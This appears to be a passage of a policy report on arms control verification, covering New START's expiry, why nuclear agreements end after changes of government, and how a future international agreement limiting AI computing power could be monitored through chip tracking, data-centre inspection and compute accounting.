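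Between visits, each country notified the other about its missiles. Every missile had its own identifying number, and Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the Votkinsk plant, so that the United States knew where to point its satellites. The two sides also exchanged recordings of flight data from up to five missile tests a year.

### From a pause to expiry

By March 2020 the two countries had used nearly all the inspections the treaty allowed them. Inspections then paused for COVID-19 and never resumed. When the United States tried to restart them in August 2022, Russia refused, arguing that sanctions and visa rules would keep its own inspectors from travelling. Inspections took place in only the first nine of the treaty's 15 years.

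Putin's suspension in February 2023 ended the rest, including the flight recordings. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Russia made its return conditional on the United States ending support for Ukraine. In March a senior Russian diplomat said that the halt included notices of missile tests (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). But a separate 1988 agreement also requires launch notices, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?* describes the two countries as still sharing them in 2026.

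On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's numerical limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same (Liang, *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*, 2025). The offer did not include inspections or data sharing. Trump called it a good idea but sent no formal answer, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump turned the offer down that day in a social media post, writing that experts should work on a "new, improved and modernized Treaty" instead (Cyprus Mail, *Trump rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment limits*, 2026).

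Six days later, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would observe the limits for as long as the United States did (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The American position was less clear. Asked whether the two governments were quietly keeping to the limits, the State Department's Christopher Yeaw replied, "I know of no such agreement" (RFE/RL).

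In November 2026 Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the three countries, with Britain and France, have held such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results.

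### Counting warheads from space

Analysts can use satellite images to count silos, submarines in port and bombers on an airfield, but only inspectors could directly establish how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone.

American intelligence has done fairly well without inspectors. In January 2025 the State Department reported high confidence that Russia had not gone far beyond the limits during 2024. But it could not determine whether Russia had complied, and said Russia might have exceeded the 1,550-warhead cap by a small number for part of the year. The Federation of American Scientists notes that this assessment relied on national technical means. The United States would therefore probably still detect a large breach, but whether a small one has occurred is now a matter of judgement. A few dozen extra warheads would make no military difference between arsenals of this size, but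 they could matter politically, because the United States would be making an accusation that it could not prove in public, as it did with the 9M729.

People outside government have lost more information. Russia's last declaration, for 1 September 2022, listed 1,549 warheads on 540 missiles and bombers. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda et al., 2026) estimates that Russia had about 1,796 warheads deployed in March 2026. Most of the difference arises because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, while the newer figure includes about 200 weapons stored at bomber bases.

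The remaining 1,596 are on missiles, which is 46 over the old cap without counting bombers. The estimate is too imprecise to show that Russia has broken its promise, and Kristensen and colleagues think Russia appears to remain within the limits. Russia has about 207 Yars missiles, so if the assumed load were wrong by one warhead per missile, the total would change by about 207.

Estimates can therefore rise without any change in the forces themselves. Kristensen and Korda's estimate of deployed warheads worldwide was about 100 higher in January 2026 than a year before, which they attribute mainly to a reassessment of Russia's deployments, along with new Chinese and Indian deployments. Public estimates also rely more heavily on what the US military releases. Kristensen and colleagues warn that the military tends to favour high, worst-case numbers, and that analysts who cite one another can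 create an echo chamber. Russia's own declarations, which American inspectors could check, used to help correct for this.

The United States probably lost more information than Russia. Russia has fewer reconnaissance satellites, but it can read American budgets and congressional testimony, and the State Department still published US totals in May 2023, after Russia had stopped supplying its own. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the United States has about 1,770 deployed warheads.

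The expiry of New START also ended the promise that neither side would interfere with the other's satellites, and both sides now depend more on those satellites. Russia has deployed a laser called Peresvet with at least five divisions of mobile missiles, and Kristensen and colleagues think one of its roles may be to blind spy satellites. The Council on Foreign Relations raises the worse possibility that analysts could suspect an attack had begun if an early-warning satellite went blind.

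In a report described by the Federation of American Scientists, Igor Morić of Princeton University and a co-author propose an agreement under which states would use national or commercial satellites to count each other's missile launchers and track each other's bombers. This could work while neither side will admit inspectors, but the number of warheads on each missile would remain an estimate.

### From uncertainty to more weapons

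Both countries hold thousands of warheads in storage, so they could deploy more without building new ones. The figures below combine estimates by the Federation of American Scientists and by Kristensen and colleagues.

| | Possible US increase | Possible Russian increase | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | Up to 800 weapons | Hundreds of weapons | Hours to weeks |
| Submarine missiles | 400–500 warheads | 200–300 warheads | Months |
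| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 warheads | About 400 warheads | Probably years |

Loading weapons onto bombers would be the fastest change and the easiest to watch, because bombers stand in the open and crews would have to move the weapons out to them. Changes to submarines and silos are harder to assess from above but slower. The United States would therefore probably notice a large Russian build-up before it was complete, but would probably not know its exact size.

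The greater risk is that planners assume the worst. Michael Elliott, who represented the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START negotiations, told the Council on Foreign Relations that without inspections, estimates will widen into a range of possibilities and commanders will "probably ask for more stuff". For example, US intelligence estimated for several years that Russia had 1,000 to 2,000 shorter-range nuclear weapons, which New START never covered. About five years ago the US military predicted a significant increase in these weapons that has not happened.

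For the long-range forces, Kristensen and colleagues calculate that Russia could in theory increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60%, from an estimated 1,800 or so warheads to nearly 2,900. A planner who receives inspection reports can assume a number close to the lower figure. Without them, a cautious planner will assume a number between the two, and the other side's planners are likely to do the same. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief US negotiator of New START, warned a Senate committee that if Washington started adding warheads, Russia could sprint ahead.

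An increase could also have causes other than lost information. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, argues for adding a modest number of warheads to American missiles because China's growing force gives the United States more targets to cover. That argument would hold even if inspectors were still counting Russian warheads every month. Some Republicans in Congress maintained in 2023 that an unenforceable agreement does nothing for American security. They had a point about limits without inspections, but the treaty's data had been useful to the United States whether or not it trusted Russia.

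### What rebuilding would take

A new treaty could recover some of this information quickly. Inspectors can count the warheads on a missile today without knowing how many it carried in 2023, so a fresh declaration and a few dozen visits would give a good picture of the deployed forces. The loss of information about those forces is therefore much less serious than the IAEA's loss of the centrifuge record in Iran, which nobody can reconstruct. Missiles in storage are harder to account for, because the notices from Votkinsk and the identifying numbers formed a running record of production that has had a gap since 2023.

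Experience will take longer to replace. The New START negotiators settled details as small as the two rolls of adhesive tape an inspector could carry, but Gottemoeller says disagreements over technical points were still inevitable. Experienced inspectors used to teach the next generation how to handle these disagreements. Elliott thinks this teaching has been interrupted but can be restored. The last inspections took place more than six years ago, and the Federation of American Scientists reports funding cuts at the State Department and other agencies that would have to carry out a new agreement.

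## How changes of government end agreements

The Agreed Framework and the Iran nuclear deal both collapsed under the first American president to inherit them, while the INF Treaty lasted until the fifth. A common claim is that ratification makes an agreement durable, meaning that it survives when a government that did not sign it takes over. The reasoning is that a new president can easily drop a predecessor's personal promise but will hesitate to abandon an agreement that two thirds of the Senate approved. At first sight, the five agreements support this claim.

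| Agreement | Legal form in the United States | Changes of party in the White House that it survived | How American participation ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed Framework (1994) | Executive agreement, no Senate approval | None | Oil shipments stopped about 22 months into the next presidency |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | Political commitment, no Senate approval | None | Withdrawal about 16 months into the next presidency |
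| INF Treaty (1987) | Ratified treaty | Three | Withdrawal in 2019, after the fourth |
| Open Skies (1992) | Ratified treaty | Three | Withdrawal in 2020, after the fourth |
| New START (2010) | Ratified treaty | Two | Expiry in 2026, after the third |

But presidents choose an agreement's legal form partly according to whether the Senate would approve a treaty. In July 2015 John Kerry, then secretary of state, told a House committee that the Iran deal was not a treaty because the Senate could no longer pass one. An agreement that can win two thirds of the Senate already has supporters in both parties, and their support may protect it better than Senate approval itself does. Party also complicates the comparison. Democratic presidents signed both deals that lacked Senate approval, and Republican presidents ended them. Republican presidents signed the INF Treaty and Open Skies, so George W.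 Bush inherited two treaties from his own party in 2001.

The size of the majority is also a poor guide to whether later presidents will keep a treaty. *The Ratification Premium*, by Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, lists the votes on 15 major arms control agreements since 1945. The Senate approved the 1972 treaty on missile defence by 88 to 2 and the INF Treaty by 93 to 5, and the United States later withdrew from both. New START passed by 71 to 26, the narrowest margin of any approved treaty on the list, and no American president withdrew from it.

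### The power to leave without a vote

The US Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to end one. For most of the nineteenth century, presidents and Congress shared the decision to end treaties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026). In 1899 President William McKinley's administration became the first to end treaty terms on its own, by dropping parts of a commercial agreement with Switzerland. Over the following century, it became usual for presidents to end treaties acting alone.

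The Supreme Court has never decided whether a president can lawfully end a treaty without Congress. In 1978 President Jimmy Carter announced the end of a defence treaty with Taiwan, and members of Congress led by Senator Barry Goldwater sued. A trial court ruled for them and an appeals court for Carter. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court threw out the case. Four justices thought that ending a treaty was a political question, which judges should leave to the president and Congress. Justice Lewis Powell voted to dismiss for a narrower reason, that Congress as a body had taken no formal step against Carter. If it had, Powell wrote, the Court would have had a duty to resolve the dispute.

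In 2019 Congress passed a law requiring the administration to notify four congressional committees at least 120 days before it told the other members of the Open Skies Treaty that the United States was leaving. The Trump administration notified the other members on 22 May 2020 without waiting the 120 days.

The delay would have mattered because of the election that November. If the administration had started the 120 days on 22 May, it could have notified the other members on 19 September at the earliest. The treaty required six months' notice, so the exit would have taken effect on 19 March 2021, two months after Joe Biden became president, and he could have cancelled it before then. Instead, the United States had left by 22 November.

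Two Democrats on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, including its chairman, said the administration had broken the law, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Completes Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal* (2020). The Justice Department had concluded in September, four months after the notice, that the law was unconstitutional because only the president may decide to leave a treaty. This went further than the department's 2018 opinion on the North American trade agreement, which reasoned that the president could withdraw partly because Congress had set no limits on doing so, as described in Lawfare's *OLC Releases Opinions on the President’s Obligations Related to NAFTA*. Congress took no formal action in response, and no court ruled on the question.

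In 2023 Congress passed a stronger law, which forbids the president to withdraw from NATO without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. The Congressional Research Service believes this is the first American law to forbid a president to leave a treaty unilaterally. It also thinks that judges would now be less likely to dismiss a dispute as a political question, because the statute is clear. It would be harder to find somebody with the right to sue, because plaintiffs must show that they were harmed individually, and the end of a treaty harms everyone. The Senate's draft would have let either chamber authorise a lawsuit, but the final version left this out. No comparable law has protected an arms control treaty.

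*Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, proposes a "mirror principle", under which Congress would normally have as large a role in leaving an agreement as the Constitution gives it in joining one. Among the five cases, this rule would have made it harder to leave the INF Treaty and Open Skies. It would have done little to protect the Agreed Framework or the Iran deal, because presidents had entered them without congressional approval.

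### The price of a Senate vote

Ratification costs some presidents more than others. Kreps and her co-authors explain why with a model of three American politicians: a president, the senator whose vote decides the outcome, and a senator who specialises in defence and sees the same intelligence as the president. Each wants to spend some share of the country's resources on the military, and the benefit of a given share *m* is

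(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *r*)

The first part is what is left for everything else. The second is the advantage over a rival that spends a share *r*, weighted by *g*, which is higher for hawks.

If the rival spends 25%, a politician with *g* = 1 also prefers 25%, a hawk with *g* = 1.44 prefers 35%, and a dove with *g* = 0.64 prefers 15%. If both countries now spend 25%, a dovish president would cut American spending even if the rival cut nothing. The deciding senator cannot see the intelligence, so when this president presents a treaty, the senator cannot tell whether the rival will comply or whether the president just wants to spend less. An endorsement from a hawkish specialist resolves this doubt, and the specialist can demand something in return, usually extra weapons spending outside the treaty. The endorsement remains credible even though everyone knows the president made concessions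 to get it, because the specialist would demand more to endorse a bad treaty.

Kreps and colleagues test this on two pairs of agreements. Richard Nixon won approval for limits on long-range missiles in 1972 by promising weapons that his administration already wanted. When Carter sought approval for a broader agreement in 1979, Senator Sam Nunn demanded a larger military budget, and Carter conceded an increase of about 4% that December. Ratification still seemed possible until the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month, and Carter shelved the treaty. George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia passed unanimously, although it contained no new means of checking compliance. Barack Obama's New START treaty was broadly similar and had stronger checks, but he promised $85 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear weapons. Even then, Jon Kyl, the senator Obama had courted most, withdrew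 support, and the administration had to find another Republican endorser.

Four agreements are a small sample, and relations with Moscow were worse in both Democratic cases, which would have made ratification harder for any president. The paper acknowledges this influence but attributes much of the difference to senators' distrust of dovish presidents. Its theory also covers only how a treaty gets through the Senate, not how long it lasts afterwards. The promise of $85 billion for modernisation won votes for New START in 2010, but it gave those senators no reason to defend the treaty in 2026, by which time the modernisation was well under way and did not depend on it.

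### What larger samples show

*Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, by Nyarko, provides the most direct evidence that ratified treaties last longer than executive agreements. It covers all 7,966 American treaties and executive agreements that the State Department's annual list reported between 1982 and 2012, and uses a method from medical research on patient survival to compare how long they lasted. A typical agreement had a 15% chance of ending within the period if it was a treaty and a 50% chance if it was an executive agreement. The gap remained after adjusting for the subject, the partner country, the president and the president's support in the Senate.

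Nyarko suspects that the political cost of a Senate vote makes a treaty a more serious promise. If so, the gap in durability between treaties and executive agreements should be wider when the president has little support in the Senate, since getting a treaty through is then harder. The gap was only slightly wider. In any given year, a treaty was about 73% less likely to end than an executive agreement when support was low, and about 69% less likely when it was high. Nyarko calls this evidence preliminary.

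The study is weaker evidence about arms control than its size suggests. Only 1% of its defence agreements were treaties, so its comparison for defence rests on very few cases. The data also end before the Iran deal.

*Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) raises the more basic objection that many agreements end because their terms set an end date. Between 1957 and 1967 the United States signed four successive deals to sell farm surpluses to Taiwan. Nyarko's method would count each expiry as a failure, although the cooperation continued throughout. Koremenos's random sample of 234 agreements from around the world has 76 that included the United States, and among those the executive agreements were much more likely to have a fixed term. Koremenos does not recalculate Nyarko's result, so it is unknown how much of the gap would remain after the correction. But the objection clearly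 applies to arms control. Nyarko's measure would treat New START and the INF Treaty alike as having ended, although New START ran to the last day its text allowed and a president withdrew the United States from the INF Treaty.

Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied alliances between pairs of countries from 1919 to 2001. They found that non-democracies were more likely to break an alliance before its scheduled end when a new leader drew support from different groups in society than the last one. Such changes had no effect in democracies. Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, found that democracies were also steadier in their votes at the United Nations and their use of sanctions. On trade, however, new leaders with different supporters changed policy in both kinds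 of country.

The American record on arms control seems to contradict this, since new presidents took the country out of four of the five agreements. The studies do not cover arms control, though, and an average over a century can hide one unusual country. Donald Trump also made three of the four departures, so they may show more about him than about democracies. George W. Bush's exits from the Agreed Framework and the missile defence treaty suggest that Trump is not the whole explanation. Alliances also differ from arms control agreements in whom they protect. Leaving an alliance offends a friend, and many voters and soldiers have ties to the alliance, while leaving an arms control treaty mostly offends a rival.

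### What happens if a new president does nothing

The United States remained in the INF Treaty and Open Skies unless a president chose to leave. The two agreements that ended soonest needed regular action from Washington to continue, which gave their opponents many chances to block that action.

The Agreed Framework needed money every year to supply North Korea with fuel oil. Republicans won control of Congress in November 1994, weeks after the Clinton administration signed the deal, and many of them disliked it. They had no vote on the agreement, but they voted on the budget that funded it. From the late 1990s Congress released the money only if the president certified that North Korea was meeting various conditions, or waived the requirement. Deliveries often ran late, which gave Pyongyang grounds to say that Washington was not keeping its side. In spring 2002 Bush declined to certify North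 Korea's compliance but signed a waiver so that the oil could continue, and deliveries stopped that November.

The Iran deal depended on the president's signature. Congress had passed the sanctions on Iran as laws, and Obama suspended them with waivers that expired every few months. The United States would break the deal if a president stopped renewing them. A 2015 law also asked the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying and that suspending sanctions was justified. Trump refused to certify in October 2017 and stopped renewing the waivers the following May.

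In March 2015, four months before the deal was complete, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke "with the stroke of a pen" an agreement that Congress had not approved. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, dismissed the letter as propaganda, but the next president did withdraw. Such a warning can also make withdrawal more likely. Companies that expect sanctions to return will hesitate to invest, so the other country gains less from complying and fewer people at home have a reason to defend the deal.

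Iran's parliament also used legislation, but for the opposite purpose, to make a government's policy hard to reverse. In late November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading Iranian nuclear scientist. Within days the parliament, which conservatives had controlled since that year's election, passed the law requiring enrichment to 20%. The law also ordered the government to stop the additional inspections unless Iran got relief from sanctions on oil and banking within about two months. President Rouhani's government opposed it as harmful to diplomacy. Biden, who had promised to return to the nuclear deal, was due to take office in seven weeks, but the law's deadline meant that Rouhani could no longer wait for an offer. In July 2021, shortly before leaving office, Rouhani complained that the law had deprived his government of its chance of an agreement.

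When Iran's next government asked for a guarantee against a second American exit, Biden's negotiators replied that no president could give one. In February 2022 Iran's new foreign minister, Hossein Amir-Abdollahian, suggested that Congress could at least issue a political statement of support. A month later 49 of the 50 Republican senators announced that they would oppose a restored deal. A treaty was out of reach, and even one approved by the Senate would not have given Iran its guarantee, because a president could have left it as Trump had left the INF Treaty and Open Skies.

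### Why exits last

Biden reversed only one of the Trump administration's decisions on these agreements. When he took office, New START had 16 days left because Trump had not agreed to extend it. The United States and Russia agreed to the extension two days before the treaty expired. The United States could extend it without another Senate vote because the text the Senate approved in 2010 already allowed an extension and neither country had withdrawn. The inspections and data exchanges also still had rules and trained staff.

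Open Skies had no such provision for returning. Legal scholars disagree about whether a president can rejoin a treaty using the Senate's original consent, and a new vote would have needed at least 17 Republicans. Congress had provided $41.5 million for 2020 to modernise the observation aircraft, and the Air Force had planned to seek another $76 million to replace them, but the Defense Department halted the programme before the exit took effect. Russia's restrictions on flights were still in place. Rejoining would have meant a legal dispute and the cost of new aircraft for an administration with many other priorities, and American satellites could supply most of the images anyway.

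The Iran deal was even harder to restore, because Iran had to reverse its own steps at the same time. Decisions Washington made after leaving the deal also got in the way. In 2019 the Trump administration designated Iran's Revolutionary Guards a foreign terrorist organisation, a measure separate from the nuclear deal. In 2022 Iran wanted the designation lifted and Biden refused, partly because lifting it would have been unpopular in Congress.

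*The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation*, a theoretical article from 2005, models a more hopeful possibility, in which other countries refuse to cooperate with a leader who has cheated, but only while that leader stays in office. Voters then have a reason to remove that leader, and cooperation can resume. Iran's behaviour in 2021 and 2022 does not fit this model. Trump had left office, but Iran wanted protection against the next such president, and Trump's return in 2025 showed that its worry was reasonable.

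States seldom replace lost arms control agreements. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) classifies 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by their kind of oversight and finds that nearly 40% had none. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START. A government that leaves a verification agreement now is therefore unlikely to get a replacement soon.

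The count comes from a two-day research event at Uppsala University for about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students. The brief write-up does not list how the team classified each agreement. It attributes the decline to a loss of trust between rivals, which is plausible, but counting agreements by decade cannot show the cause. The team also did not examine changes of government. *Trust but Quantify*, by another team at the same event, scored 31 agreements on how thoroughly they checked compliance. START I, a 1991 treaty that expired on schedule in 2009, came first, followed by New START, the INF Treaty and the Iran deal. The scores depend on weights the team chose, but three of the top four agreements have broken down or lost their inspections early, so thorough checking evidently did not keep governments in them.

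### Leaving under the same leader

Some exits happened without a change of government. Kim Jong Il led North Korea both when it accepted the Agreed Framework in 1994 and when it expelled the inspectors in 2002. Rouhani was president when Iran signed the nuclear deal and when it first exceeded the limits, and Ali Khamenei, who had the final say, was supreme leader throughout. Putin agreed to extend New START in 2021 and suspended Russia's participation in 2023.

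In the first two cases, the change of government was in the United States. North Korea and Iran acted after a new American president had stopped delivering what the previous one had promised. That does not excuse North Korea's enrichment programme, which began while Clinton was still in office. But these cases suggest that a leader's long tenure does little to protect an agreement with a country whose leaders change every four or eight years.

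Russia's suspension of New START is the clearest counterexample. Neither country had changed leaders since the extension. The change was the war in Ukraine, which was outside the treaty's subject. Putin was also in power when Russia developed and deployed the 9M729. Like Trump, he had inherited the INF Treaty, which Mikhail Gorbachev had signed. But Putin had observed it for several years before the first tests that the United States objected to, and Russia's complaints about it concerned other countries' missiles more than Gorbachev's policies.

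The INF Treaty had already survived a much larger upheaval, the breakup of the Soviet Union in 1991. Several new states inherited the Soviet obligations, and Boris Yeltsin's Russia could have disowned a treaty signed by the government it had replaced, but it kept admitting American inspectors for another ten years. Yeltsin wanted good relations with the West and had no use for the banned missiles, so the change of government did not harm the treaty.

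## What a compute agreement would monitor, and what would remain after it ended

No government has yet agreed to limit its AI computing power or to let others check it. Any account of a compute agreement must therefore rely on proposals, estimates and comparisons with the weapons cases. The closest thing to an agreement is a dialogue that the United States and China set up in autumn 2026.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

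President Trump and President Xi met in Washington in late September. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported on 25 September that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026) reported that by the next day the two governments had announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that they had also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

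The incident channel sets no limits, and neither side can use it to check the other because each government decides what to report. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, wanted the November round to settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what would happen if one side failed to report. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, expected the talks to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

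Neither government appears to have published a result from that round by early December. On 24 November a column by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese magazine Caixin still gave November as the date for the next dialogue. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that both wanted "minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

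That promise would be very hard to verify, because outsiders cannot see who or what gave an order. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) expect detailed rules on AI in weapons to face severe political obstacles and consider large data centres a more workable place to start. Even there, the two governments are mostly moving away from cooperation. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

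### From declarations to hidden sites

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that inspectors confirm two things: that a state's declared computing follows the rules, and that the state has no undeclared large-scale computing. The proposal covers only computing that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, so it would not affect most business and university computing.

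The process would start with a declaration, as New START's did. Each state would list its AI data centres and the number of chips in each. A complete Chinese list would include any chips that reached the country in breach of American export controls, so Beijing would have a reason to leave some out.

Inspectors would then visit each site, count the chips, compare them with the list, and install cameras to show whether any were removed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this could begin at once if governments allowed it.

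Chips could also report their location. A server in a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. Replies to several servers narrow the area. The chip proves its identity with a secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could make another machine answer in the chip's place, and Scher and Thiergart regard this as the method's main security problem.

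New chips are easier to follow because few companies can make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, Taiwan's TSMC produces almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms supply the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Under an agreement, monitors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a declared data centre. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites.

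Chips already in circulation are harder to monitor. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Using these figures, Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, expect that further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million and leave something like a million chips unaccounted for. Epoch AI had also located the data centres for only 15% of the chips, though it had looked only for the largest sites.

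Whether a satellite can find a hidden data centre depends mostly on the site's cooling equipment. Researchers measure clusters in equivalents of the H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. A site with 10,000 H100 equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs a large cooling plant, which looks out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. One program that searches satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that size. Electricity records are also less useful for finding small sites, because there are many more candidates to check. By one estimate, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

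The 10,000-chip threshold rests on a single analysis of public data. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites, and a state that deliberately hides a site might be able to conceal a larger one. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

### What a cluster was used for

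The same chips can train a model, run one for customers or simulate the weather, so a count of chips does not show whether a state is keeping to a limit on training. Scher and Thiergart propose compute accounting, in which each data centre records what its chips did and shows that the remaining chip time is too little for a forbidden training run.

Suppose an agreement caps training runs at 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications), the limit in one of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. If it achieves 40% of that, a run at the cap takes about 7 million chip-hours. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm how 6.9 million of them were used, the remaining 0.3 million are about 4% of the amount needed to exceed the cap.

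A gap of 300,000 chip-hours looks safe for one month, but two years of such gaps add up to 7.2 million, enough for a forbidden training run in instalments. Developers can save a half-trained model and resume later, so inspectors would have to keep a running total, as the IAEA does for uranium. Inspectors could not fill a gap in the register afterwards, just as they cannot fill the gap in Iran's centrifuge record.

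A register is of little use unless inspectors can check its accuracy. Reading the code and data would expose some of the most valuable secrets a company or government has. New START solved a small version of this problem by letting each side drape covers over its re-entry vehicles during inspections. For AI, one proposal is to rerun a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides have vetted and trust. If the results match, the entry in the register is probably true.

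Baker and colleagues describe devices outside the chips that could supply evidence for such tests. Network taps would record the data passing between chips, and sensors would measure the chips' power use. Software would then compare the readings with the declared work without showing either to the other side. Lawfare describes the underlying cryptography, which lets one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is genuine. Harack and colleagues' version needs special verification hardware in each data centre, as well as a separate data centre that the two sides have verified together.

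Scher and Thiergart also suggest making some training physically impractical. Inspectors could divide a site into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Each group could still answer users' questions, which requires little outside traffic, but the groups could not efficiently exchange the much larger volumes of data needed to train a big model together.

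### Which checks are ready

| Task | Available now, given access | Still to be developed |
|---|---|---|
| Counting declared chips | Inspectors and cameras | Location reports that a state cannot fake |
| Tracking new chips | A small number of manufacturers to watch | An international register |
| Finding undeclared sites | Satellite images of large sites, intelligence, whistleblowers | Reliable detection below about 10,000 H100s |
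| Confirming how chips were used | Interviews with staff | Network taps, sensors, a data centre both sides trust |
| Testing a declared model | Basic versions of secure processing on chips | Protection against a determined state, and better tests |

The methods available now are old ones such as interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence. Baker and colleagues judge that these could provide some assurance with little preparation, but nobody knows how much, because that depends on how loyal a violator's staff are and how well they lie. A state could probably get around monitoring devices on and beside the chips until engineers have solved a long list of problems. Baker and colleagues nonetheless think six largely independent kinds of check are achievable, so a state that defeated one would still face the others.

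The technical forecasts are already becoming outdated. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one type of secure processor, which would sit beside an AI chip and supervise its work, in less than two years. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) still describes the mechanisms as varying in maturity and needing research and testing. The paper groups the methods into oversight, mathematical proof and infrastructure. Its joint authorship by Chinese and Western researchers may matter as much as its content, because neither side is likely to trust devices that only the other has designed.

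### What would remain after exit

If a government expelled the inspectors while such an agreement was in force, data centres would be the easiest thing to keep track of. Large ones, like missile silos, do not move, and satellites can photograph them without permission. Outsiders would lose the cooperation of electricity companies and any right to fly over the country, but they could still see a site grow or a power station go up next to it. They could not see what the chips were running, much as satellites cannot count the warheads under a missile's nose cone.

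Chips would pose a similar problem to Iran's centrifuges. Inspectors who returned after three years could count the chips the state showed them but would have no way of knowing about the rest. However, most of the production record might survive because the factories are in only a few countries. Iran made its own rotors, so it could stop the record when it chose. A government that buys chips made with Taiwanese and South Korean parts cannot stop the manufacturers from keeping a list, provided that those countries stay in the agreement. This advantage would shrink as China makes more of its own chips. Bessent says that China is trying to do so and is probably many years behind.

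Unlike uranium, chips also become obsolete. An uncounted stock would matter less as newer generations appeared, although better training methods would partly offset this.

A compute agreement would be easier to reverse than even the Agreed Framework. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that inspectors switch off any hardware whose use they cannot verify. North Korea needed weeks to restart its frozen plant, but a data centre might need only days. The proposals also favour moving chips into a limited number of monitored sites. This would make inspection easier, but a state that left the agreement would already have its chips gathered in places suited to a large training run. Destroying chips would be harder to undo, but few governments would agree to destroy equipment that also runs commercial services.

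A recount would reveal that a cylinder of uranium had been moved out of a store, but not that model weights had been copied, because copying leaves the original file unchanged. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Inspectors could confirm that a declared model was the one they had tested, but not that a state had deleted its last copy of another model.

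The best protection is to prevent copies of the weights from being made, and Scher and Thiergart suggest holding the weights inside closely monitored data centres. Once monitoring ends, outsiders should assume that copies exist elsewhere. A state would therefore leave the agreement with every model it had trained under it, including any trained in breach of it, and could build on those models instead of starting from nothing. One of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten list caps training at 10²⁴ operations for a new model and 10²³ for further training of an existing one. The lower cap seems to reflect a judgement that improving an old model can be dangerous with a tenth of the compute.

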